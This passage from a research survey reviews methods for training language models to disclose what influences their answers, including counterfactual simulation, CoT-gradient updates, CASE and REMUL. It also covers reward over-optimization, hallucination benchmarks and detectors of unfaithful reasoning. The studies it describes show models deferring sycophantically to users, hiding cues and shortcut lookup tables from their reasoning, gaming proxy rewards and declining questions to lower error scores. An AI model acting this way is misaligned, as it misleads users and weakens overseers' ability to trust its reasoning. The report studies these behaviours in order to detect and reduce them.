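With gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four data sets covering logical entailment, law and two kinds of ethical question. When the monitor was given only the answers, its G-mean hardly changed, so the improvement came from the reasoning. On the entailment questions, recall rose from 12% to 87% with a false-positive rate below 3%. Calculating the G-mean from these rates gives a rise of at least 57 points, more than the reported maximum of 48, so the recall and G-mean figures probably average over the cues differently.

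In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and the prompt ends with the user's opinion that it wasn't. Before training, the model argued that the act was minor and answered "no". After training, it first reasoned that most people would judge the act unacceptable, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered "no". The model remained sycophantic, but a reader could now see this in its reasoning.

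The gains also carried over to some new conditions. All the figures here are G-means:

| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, cues absent from training | 35% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B, cues absent from training | 35% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medical exam questions absent from training | 25% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B, cues for an option | 34% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B, cues against an option | 53% | 57% |

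The last row concerns *dissuading* cues, such as a comment in the prompt that marks an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts trained the model directly on these cues. It learned the training examples perfectly, but the disclosure didn't carry over to new questions with the same cues. They point to earlier evidence that language models handle negation poorly, which may explain this result. A model that discloses one kind of influence may not disclose the opposite kind.

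On general counterfactuals, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four data sets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning, since the simulator improved just as much without seeing the reasoning. Accuracy did not improve on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

A separate experiment by Hase and Potts suggests a reason. They moved the cue into the counterfactual, so the model had to explain in advance how it would treat a cue it had not seen. The trained model guessed which cue to discuss. Reasoning can more easily cover an influence visible in the prompt than every way the question might change.

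### Rewriting compared with other ways to get disclosure

Much of the improvement came from rewriting. Hase and Potts compared it with reinforcement learning that sampled eight chains per question and rewarded the ones that helped the simulator. Rewriting brought the G-mean to 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning needed more than ten. On new cues, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain from 137 words to 187, whereas the average after rewriting was 133. Reinforcement learning probably lagged because a model that almost never mentions a cue gives it little to reinforce.

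Miles Turpin and colleagues had used rewriting in 2025 for *verbalization fine-tuning*. A judge model reads the reasoning behind answers that a cue changed. If the judge can't tell that the cue had an effect, a language model adds an explicit mention of it, and the model is trained on the result with SFT. Hase and Potts compared this with their own method on gpt-oss-120b. Verbalization fine-tuning raised the G-mean by 5 points, while their method raised it by 27, with higher recall and fewer false positives. An independent comparison would carry more weight.

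Prompting a model to disclose what drove its answer helps less than training it to do so. The best of four prompts, which described the simulation test to Qwen3-235B, raised the model's G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. Training usually lowered task accuracy by one or two points, perhaps because the method doesn't reward correct answers. A small version of the training on gpt-oss-20b cost about $6 and took two and a half hours.

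### Changing the update instead of the reward

Simulation requires a second model and pairs of prompts designed around particular influences. Jia and colleagues tried to avoid both by asking how information reaches the answer. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. In faithful reasoning, whatever matters in the prompt reaches the answer through the reasoning, along the path P → C → A. An unfaithful model also uses a shortcut, P → A. They define three properties of a faithful chain:

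- *Sufficiency:* the reasoning determines the answer. Formally, the entropy H(A | C) is low. If an outside model that reads only the reasoning is split evenly between two answers, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives one of them 99%, the entropy is 0.08 bits.
- *Completeness:* once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. A hidden cue violates this condition.
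- *Necessity:* changing the reasoning changes the answer. A transcript alone can't show this.

A chain of reasoning can have one property without the others. For example, if a model chooses B because a professor suggested it, a polished argument for B is sufficient, since any reader would conclude B, but it leaves out the professor's suggestion.

To measure completeness, Jia and colleagues hide the prompt while the model produces its answer and compute the KL divergence between the answer probabilities with and without the prompt. If the model gives answer B a probability of 90% normally and 50% with the prompt hidden, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. To measure necessity, they hide the reasoning instead.

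A second pair of measures uses gradients to estimate how strongly a small change in each token's internal representation would affect the loss on the answer. The prompt's share of the total sensitivity indicates reliance on the shortcut, and the reasoning's share indicates how necessary the reasoning is. If the prompt accounts for 3 units of sensitivity, the reasoning for 6 and the answer itself for 1, the prompt's share is 30% and the reasoning's is 60%.

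They tested the measures on two models whose order of faithfulness they knew. On science questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%, according to four judge models. The entropy and gradient measures ranked the two models correctly. The necessity measure based on hiding the reasoning ranked them in the wrong order, since hiding it changed Qwen3-8B's answers less. This may be because the prompt already contained the hinted answer, so a model could still reach it without its reasoning. The KL measure of completeness became unstable when the model was almost certain of its answer. Ranking one pair of models correctly is only modest support for the entropy and gradient measures.

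### Four ways to weaken the shortcut

Jia and colleagues then used the same idea in training. Their methods keep GRPO's rollouts, rewards and advantages and alter only the calculation that changes the parameters. In the code-repair task, the methods differed in how often the reasoning revealed the lookup table:

| Method | Change to the update | Lookup table visible in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
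| Ordinary GRPO | None | Almost never |
| Update mask | The answer tokens can't attend to the prompt | Much more often |
| Gradient mask | They can, but the update can't strengthen that link | Almost never |
| CoT gradient | Only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to parameter changes | Most consistently |
| FACT | A small disturbance makes the prompt's internal representation less reliable | Much more often |

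FACT computes the disturbance as δ = ε · sign(∇L), a step of size ε in the direction that raises the training loss L. This should raise the loss most when the model's answer depends directly on fine details of the prompt, so the update favours reaching the answer through the reasoning.

The methods made it easier to detect when the models wrote lookup tables, which helps a developer who reads the reasoning and acts on it, but none of the methods stopped the models from writing them.

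In hinted arithmetic, all four methods raised the share of chains that contained the guessed number. This is weak evidence of disclosure, because a chain could reach the professor's number without crediting the professor. Jia and colleagues therefore changed the number either in the prompt or in the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. With ordinary GRPO, changing the prompt had an increasingly larger effect than changing the reasoning. With the two masks and the CoT gradient, changing the reasoning had about as much effect as changing the prompt, or more. The CoT gradient also gave much higher accuracy when the guess was wrong, so in this task it reduced the model's reliance on the hint as well as exposing it.

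The masks needed too much memory and computing for the mathematics task, so the researchers compared only the CoT gradient with ordinary GRPO. The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. With the CoT gradient, explicit disclosure of hints held steady, and a looser measure that also counts implicit mentions rose to about 90%. Both measures fell under ordinary GRPO. The model had seen no hints in training, so this result is better evidence of a general change than success on the cues used for training.

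Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, keep the mask in place after training. They first run SFT on four versions of each example:

- the ordinary question, reasoning and answer;
- the same question with reasoning that leads to a different answer;
- a question with a misleading cue but the original reasoning and answer;
- the original reasoning and answer with the question removed.

The model learns to write reasoning only from the first version, and it learns from the others to give whatever answer the reasoning supports. When the deployed model answers, a mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the question but still lets them attend to the options.

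Their overall score combines four tests, such as replacing the reasoning with dots to see whether the answer changes. (It is also called a G-mean, but it differs from Hase and Potts's measure.) Across three models and four data sets, their method scored on average 37% higher, in relative terms, than the best competing method, with about the same accuracy. Most of the gain came from the mask. On easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.165 at the start, 0.217 with the training alone, 0.627 with the mask alone and 0.646 with both.

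The mask's success on these tests follows partly from its design. If the answer tokens can't attend to the question, replacing the reasoning with dots is bound to disrupt the answer. Wang and colleagues also note that the model's internal states at the reasoning tokens can carry information from the question. A cue could therefore still affect the answer without appearing in the written reasoning, and their tests don't measure whether cues appear there.

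### Faithfulness and correctness rewards in conflict

Developers want a model's answers to be right as well as honestly explained, and the obvious approach is to reward both. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, found that this worked badly. Their method, REMUL, starts from the idea that other models should be able to follow faithful reasoning to the same conclusion:

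1. The model in training, the *speaker*, writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program cuts the reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
3. Three *listener* models continue from each cut and give their own answers.
4. The speaker earns a point for each of the nine answers that matches its own, whether or not that answer is correct.

The combined reward added three points for a correct answer, so a wrong answer that all the listeners reached scored 9, while a correct one that they reached in five of nine attempts scored 8. The correctness part of the reward stagnated during combined training, although it rose when the researchers trained on it alone.

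The remedy is to separate the two goals. GRPO first trains the speaker on the listener reward only. SFT then trains a small set of added parameters on correct answers. The SFT loss covers only the answer tokens, so it doesn't directly train the model to change its reasoning.

The table gives averages for Qwen3-14B over four reasoning tests. *Hint disclosure* is the share of changed answers for which the model cites the hint. The last two columns are scores from 0 to 1. The first score is higher if the model needs more of its reasoning to answer correctly, and the second is higher if mistakes inserted into the reasoning affect the answer more.

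| Training | Accuracy | Hint disclosure | Needs its reasoning | Affected by mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Correctness reward | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Listener reward | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Both rewards together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Reward for citing hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |

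REMUL kept most of both benefits, but its gains over the untrained model were small. One of the four tests had only 120 questions, so a two-point rise in accuracy there means only two or three more correct answers. When the researchers repeated two of the tests with one randomly chosen listener instead of three, accuracy fell slightly below the untrained model's on both, and disclosure did not consistently improve.

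The listener reward can also miss undisclosed influences on the answer. If a professor's opinion led the speaker to B and the speaker then wrote a persuasive case for B without mentioning that opinion, the listeners would probably also choose B and the speaker would receive the full reward. In Jia and colleagues' terms, the reward encourages sufficiency but doesn't test completeness. Disclosure still rose by 2.5 points with REMUL, perhaps because reasoning that other models can follow tends to leave less out.

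### Whether to reward reasoning text at all

Some developers prefer not to apply any reward to the chain of thought. They worry that pressure on reasoning text can make it less revealing, which would weaken one of the few ways to find out why a model acted as it did. OpenAI's stated practice in September 2026 was to hide the chain of thought from its automated graders. The same concern applies to the step checks in FSPO and FaithRL, which also reward the content of the reasoning.

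However, leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. Jia and colleagues' ordinary GRPO runs used no reward for the reasoning, yet disclosure was low or falling in all three tasks. The correctness reward in the REMUL experiments also lowered disclosure slightly.

Supporters of faithfulness training reply that it rewards a model for disclosing what drove its answer, not for sounding sensible. Hase and Potts take no position on what a model should count as evidence. Their method rewards the kind of reasoning that openly defers to the user in the donut example, although few judges would call it good. A critic that rated how sensible the reasoning sounded would have given a higher score to the earlier version, which hid the deference.

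How well this reply works depends on the reward. When Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded the model simply for citing hints, disclosure rose by more than 12 points, but accuracy and both other faithfulness scores fell below their starting values. The model had learned to mention hints without depending more on its reasoning. Counterfactual Simulation Training guards against empty mentions, because claiming a false influence misleads the simulator and lowers the score. But Hase and Potts did not report whether their models depended more on their reasoning afterwards, so we can't tell from these two experiments whether the safeguard is enough.

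The CoT gradient partly avoids the dispute because it raised disclosure without a critic reading the reasoning. The evidence for it comes from models of up to 12 billion parameters and from fairly obvious shortcuts. Developers who do reward disclosure can keep some kinds of cue out of training, as Hase and Potts did with six of their twelve main cues. If disclosure rises only on the cues used in training, the model has probably learned what to write about those cues rather than a general habit of saying what influenced it.

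## Testing whether the correction worked

A fall in the hallucination rate may be limited to cases like those in training, just as a model may learn to disclose only the cues it was trained on. The reward may have risen because the answers became more accurate, because the policy learned to make false claims that the critic misses, or because it now declines most questions. A single score can't distinguish these explanations, so a developer needs several tests.

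### Seven tests and the failures they expose

Each test should compare the trained model with the starting model, and preferably also with a version trained on the same prompts using a simpler method such as SFT.

1. *Score the answers with a critic that had no part in training.* This exposes reward hacking. Changing the judge model is not enough if the new judge searches the same documents, because it will probably miss many of the same false claims.
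2. *Ask about subjects that were absent from training.* This exposes memorization. A random split of the questions can leave near-copies on both sides. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities in a set of 4,326. All questions that share a subject or a source document should go on the same side of the split.
3. *Mix answerable and unanswerable questions.* A model that never declines fails on the unanswerable ones, such as a question about a passage that lacks the relevant sentence. A model that declines too readily fails on the answerable ones, as the R-Tuning model did on school mathematics.
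4. *Report coverage beside the error rate.* This exposes models that make few errors only because they rarely answer. In one ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. The company divides wrong answers by all the questions a model did not get right, so MiniCPM5-1B declined or only partly answered 99% of those questions.
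5. *Test other skills.* This exposes forgetting and duller writing, which the ten utility tests of Chen, Asai and colleagues were meant to catch. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the same risk more generally: gains in safety can reduce accuracy, and gains in privacy can reduce fairness.
6. *Repeat the training with several random seeds.* A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as which rollouts it samples. Repetition exposes lucky runs. Running the test again on one trained model does not replace it, because that measures only the noise in the test.
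7. *Have people review a sample of the verdicts.* This exposes mistakes that the automatic critics share. Haas and colleagues had a grading model mark each response ten times and then read the responses on which its marks disagreed most. That finds doubtful verdicts cheaply but misses confident mistakes, so reviewers should also read a random sample, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

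The order saves work. If an independent critic finds no improvement, there is little reason to pay for more training runs or human reviewers.

### Two models on 100 questions

Suppose model A gets 50 questions right and 50 wrong. Model B gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and declines the other 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right / all) | 50% | 45% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong / all) | 50% | 15% |
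| Coverage (answered / all) | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 50% | 75% |

If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ, model A scores 50 − 50λ and model B scores 45 − 15λ. B is ahead when

45 − 15λ > 50 − 50λ, so 35λ > 5 and λ > 1/7

Preferring model A therefore makes sense only if a false answer does less than one seventh as much harm as a right answer does good. But if λ is above 3, B's score is negative, and a model that declined every question would beat both.

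Accuracy among answered questions shows whether B chose well when it declined. If A declined 40 questions at random, it would have about 30 right and 30 wrong answers left. Its hallucination rate would fall to 30%, but its accuracy among answered questions would stay at 50%. B's 75% shows that it either mostly declined questions it would have got wrong or knows more than A.

A test of 100 questions is too small to show whether B lost accuracy. If the two results come from independent samples, the 95% interval for the 35-point fall in wrong answers runs from about 23 to 47 points. The interval for the 5-point fall in right answers runs from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of 9.

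### When the reward rises and quality falls

The first test in the list matters most late in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy trains for a long time against an imperfect reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and called its score the *gold* reward. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained a policy against a proxy with PPO and tracked both scores.

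The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, this formula fitted the gold score:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
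|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |

In the experiments, the proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. Between a KL divergence of 4 and one of 36, it would therefore about triple while the gold score halved, and a developer who tracked only the proxy score would see steady improvement.

Random noise in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy equals true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with an average of 0. A response with proxy score x then has an expected true quality of

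x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of every gain in the proxy is a real gain in quality. True quality would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. It did fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must break these assumptions or that something else caused the fall. For instance, the policy may reach unusual responses that the proxy consistently overrates. Wilson and colleagues similarly found that random errors left the direction of the update intact, while systematic errors could reverse it.

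Larger proxy reward models and more labels gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly improved on chance. A larger policy did not over-optimize more than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, without raising the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

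Recent work asks how far a given amount of data lets a policy move. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplies the gold scores, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters are the proxies. They train on up to 300,000 comparisons of responses to 1,000 prompts. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min{ log M, K } )

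where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The formula fitted the measurements closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%. The logarithm makes extra labels a slow remedy. If data is the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, and the gain by only about 22%. Allowing a larger divergence without more data adds nothing and risks over-optimization. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, so the formula may not carry over exactly to GRPO.

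The self-training runs of Shafayat and colleagues (2025) showed the same pattern in reinforcement learning, but with a more abrupt decline. A developer can find the peak by saving the model at intervals and scoring each saved version with an independent critic. Choosing the highest-scoring version favours versions that did well on those questions by chance, so the final test needs new questions.

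### What the factual benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks can supply some of the independent questions. Two prominent ones test short facts that the model has to recall without searching.

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used an automated agent to write the questions from authoritative sources and to remove easy or ambiguous ones. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. Another model marks each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the main score is

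Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

This scoring rule is the error penalty with λ = 1, the same rule as TruthRL's reward. A model that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 questions, which Haas and colleagues selected from OpenAI's SimpleQA after removing duplicates, ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers. Its main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy among answered questions. This simplifies to

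F1 = 2 × correct / (all questions + answered questions)

An extra guess raises the F1 score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 56% therefore gains by guessing whenever it is more than 28% sure, while under the Omniscience Index the threshold is 50%. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the same questions, reports only the share answered correctly, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it.

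The choice of score can change which model wins. Here are models A and B again:

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct (Epoch AI) | 50% | 45% |
| F1 (SimpleQA Verified) | 50% | 56% |
| Omniscience Index | 0 | 30 |
| "Hallucination rate" (AA-Omniscience) | 100% | 27% |

The last row shows why published hallucination rates need conversion before anyone compares them. Jackson and colleagues divide wrong answers by the questions the model did not get right, so A scores 100% although half its answers are correct. Multiplying their rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions answered wrongly, the definition used elsewhere in this report. Some results from the launch in November 2025 look quite different after this step:

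| Model | Correct | Published hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

The two rates for Claude 4.1 Opus are calculated from its accuracy and its index of 4.8, the highest at launch. Claude 4.5 Haiku has a much lower published rate than Claude 4.1 Opus, but it gives fewer than half as many correct answers, and its index is about −6.

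In a later, undated ranking by Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 is the most accurate model, with 57% correct, and a version of Grok 4.20 has the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. The benchmark has since moved to version 1.1, so newer scores may not be comparable with those from its launch. When SimpleQA Verified launched in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with an F1 of 55.6%, ahead of GPT-5.

Cleaning a benchmark can change a model's score as much as training does. Haas and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 56.5% to 58.4% when they replaced exact numerical answers with acceptable ranges, although the model and the set of questions stayed the same. A developer who reports a two-point gain should therefore check that both versions of the model were tested with the same questions, reference answers and grading prompt.

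Both benchmarks use deliberately hard questions, so their error rates don't predict how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) comes closer with questions that reflect what many users ask, though it too keeps only those that models find difficult. It also requires Wikipedia to support every answer, so a wrong answer more probably reflects poor recall than a fact missing from the training data. None of these short questions tests longer writing such as biographies or reports, and *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, left open whether better short answers lead to better long ones.

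### Scores with and without an explanation

A high rank on these benchmarks is weak evidence about the effect of training on automated feedback. GPT-5.5 may recall more facts than GPT-5 because of its size, its training text or its later training, and a ranking of finished models can't separate these causes.

The medical model Baichuan-M3 is a more informative case because its developers described the reward and compared training with and without it. That comparison supports a claim about the method, though it comes from the developers. For commercial models, the equivalent evidence would be a comparison of two versions that differ only in the feedback, with coverage reported for both.

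### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

Factual benchmarks have reference answers, but nobody has an equivalent record of what led a model to its answer, so researchers compare automatic detectors of unfaithful reasoning with expert judgement. Shen and colleagues ran eleven detectors on the chains of thought they had labelled for FaithCoT-Bench. Some detectors edit or remove reasoning steps and check whether the answer changes, some use token probabilities, and two ask a language model to judge the text.

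The judges usually did best, but on biology questions answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing steps had an F1 of 67% and the better judge only 43%. The judges' performance also depended on which model's reasoning they read. On TruthfulQA, the better judge had an F1 of 76% for Qwen2.5 7B and 51% for Gemini, while random guessing scored 35% for both. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful reasoning.

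Judging the whole chain generally worked better than checking each step for errors. This fits the distinction between unsupported steps and unfaithful reasoning, because a chain can contain a mistake and still show how the model reached its answer.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested whether the detectors recognize unfaithful reasoning or merely wrong answers. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen unfaithful chain higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, where 0.5 is chance.

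| Detector | All chains | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing only whether the answer was wrong | 0.70 | – | – |
| Best non-judge metrics | 0.63–0.65 | 0.63–0.67 | Not detectably above chance |
| Judge model (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

No metric did better than checking whether the answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, the metrics did not reliably distinguish honest mistakes from unfaithful reasoning, although the confidence intervals do not rule out a small effect. The judge could still distinguish the two, but less well.

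One widely used metric removes each reasoning step in turn and measures how much the probability of the answer changes, on the assumption that the answer depends on the reasoning if the reasoning is faithful. Its AUROC was 0.35, so chains the experts judged unfaithful tended to get higher faithfulness scores. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again without the missing step, whereas a rationalization supports the answer only when all its steps are present. The result also gives less reason to trust scores that reward a model for depending on its reasoning, such as one used in the REMUL experiments, unless cue tests agree with them.

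In the released labels, 233 of 340 unfaithful chains, or 69%, ended in wrong answers, which leaves 107 with correct answers. In the original paper's counts, 204 of 389, or 52%, ended in wrong answers, which leaves 185. Angdembay and colleagues also note that the annotators could probably see whether an answer was right, which may have influenced their labels.

This link between correctness and faithfulness can make training look more effective than it was. The released labels mark 14% of chains with right answers and 45% of those with wrong answers as unfaithful. If training raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 80% and changes neither rate, the overall share of unfaithful chains still falls from 29% to 20%. Developers should report faithfulness separately for right and wrong answers.

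Detectors also vary from run to run. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested six families of detector on 14,996 reasoning chains. They attribute over 80% of the instability in the verdicts to random seeds, and the rest to changes such as paraphrasing that should not affect a verdict. Combining detectors trained with four seeds removed most of the instability. All the existing detectors lost at least 0.15 in AUROC on new domains, models or languages, so a detector needs to be validated again on the trained model's own reasoning.

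### Shorter reasoning as a test case

Developers often train models to reason in fewer tokens because long chains are expensive. A length reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning, but training with one could still remove the part that explains the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It used three kinds of length pressure: a fixed limit, a target length stated in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other rollouts for the same problem.

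They measured faithfulness by asking other models to predict the trained model's answer to a related question, with and without its reasoning on the original one. If a_no and a_cot are the accuracies without and with the reasoning, the score is

(a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

If the reasoning raises the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of their errors and scores 33%.

The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. For Olmo3-7B, a target length cut the reasoning by about 70%, and the score fell from 38% to about 21%. But when rollouts were rewarded for being shorter than others, Qwen3-8B's reasoning became 65% shorter and its score rose from 30% to 33%.

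In most of the settings where the score fell, over half of the drop came from the model answering less consistently. If a model answers "yes" to the same question 60% of the time, no explanation lets an observer predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level and named glucose as its reason. After training with a medium target length, it still named glucose, but its answers no longer reliably depended on glucose, and its score on those questions fell from 77% to 12%. Asking each question several times, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues did, distinguishes inconsistent answers from reasoning that leaves something out.

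Cue tests on the same models gave a milder result. A monitor that read only the reasoning could still detect when a user's views had swayed the answer. Its score, which combines correct detections and correct dismissals on a scale from 0 to 1, never fell by more than 0.08 in these tests. But when the cue was a misleading remark added to a medical question, the shortest target length lowered the score by more than 0.2 for all three models. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the remark. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned it as agreeing with a conclusion supposedly reached on medical grounds, so a simple search for the cue in the reasoning would have counted many of those responses as disclosures.
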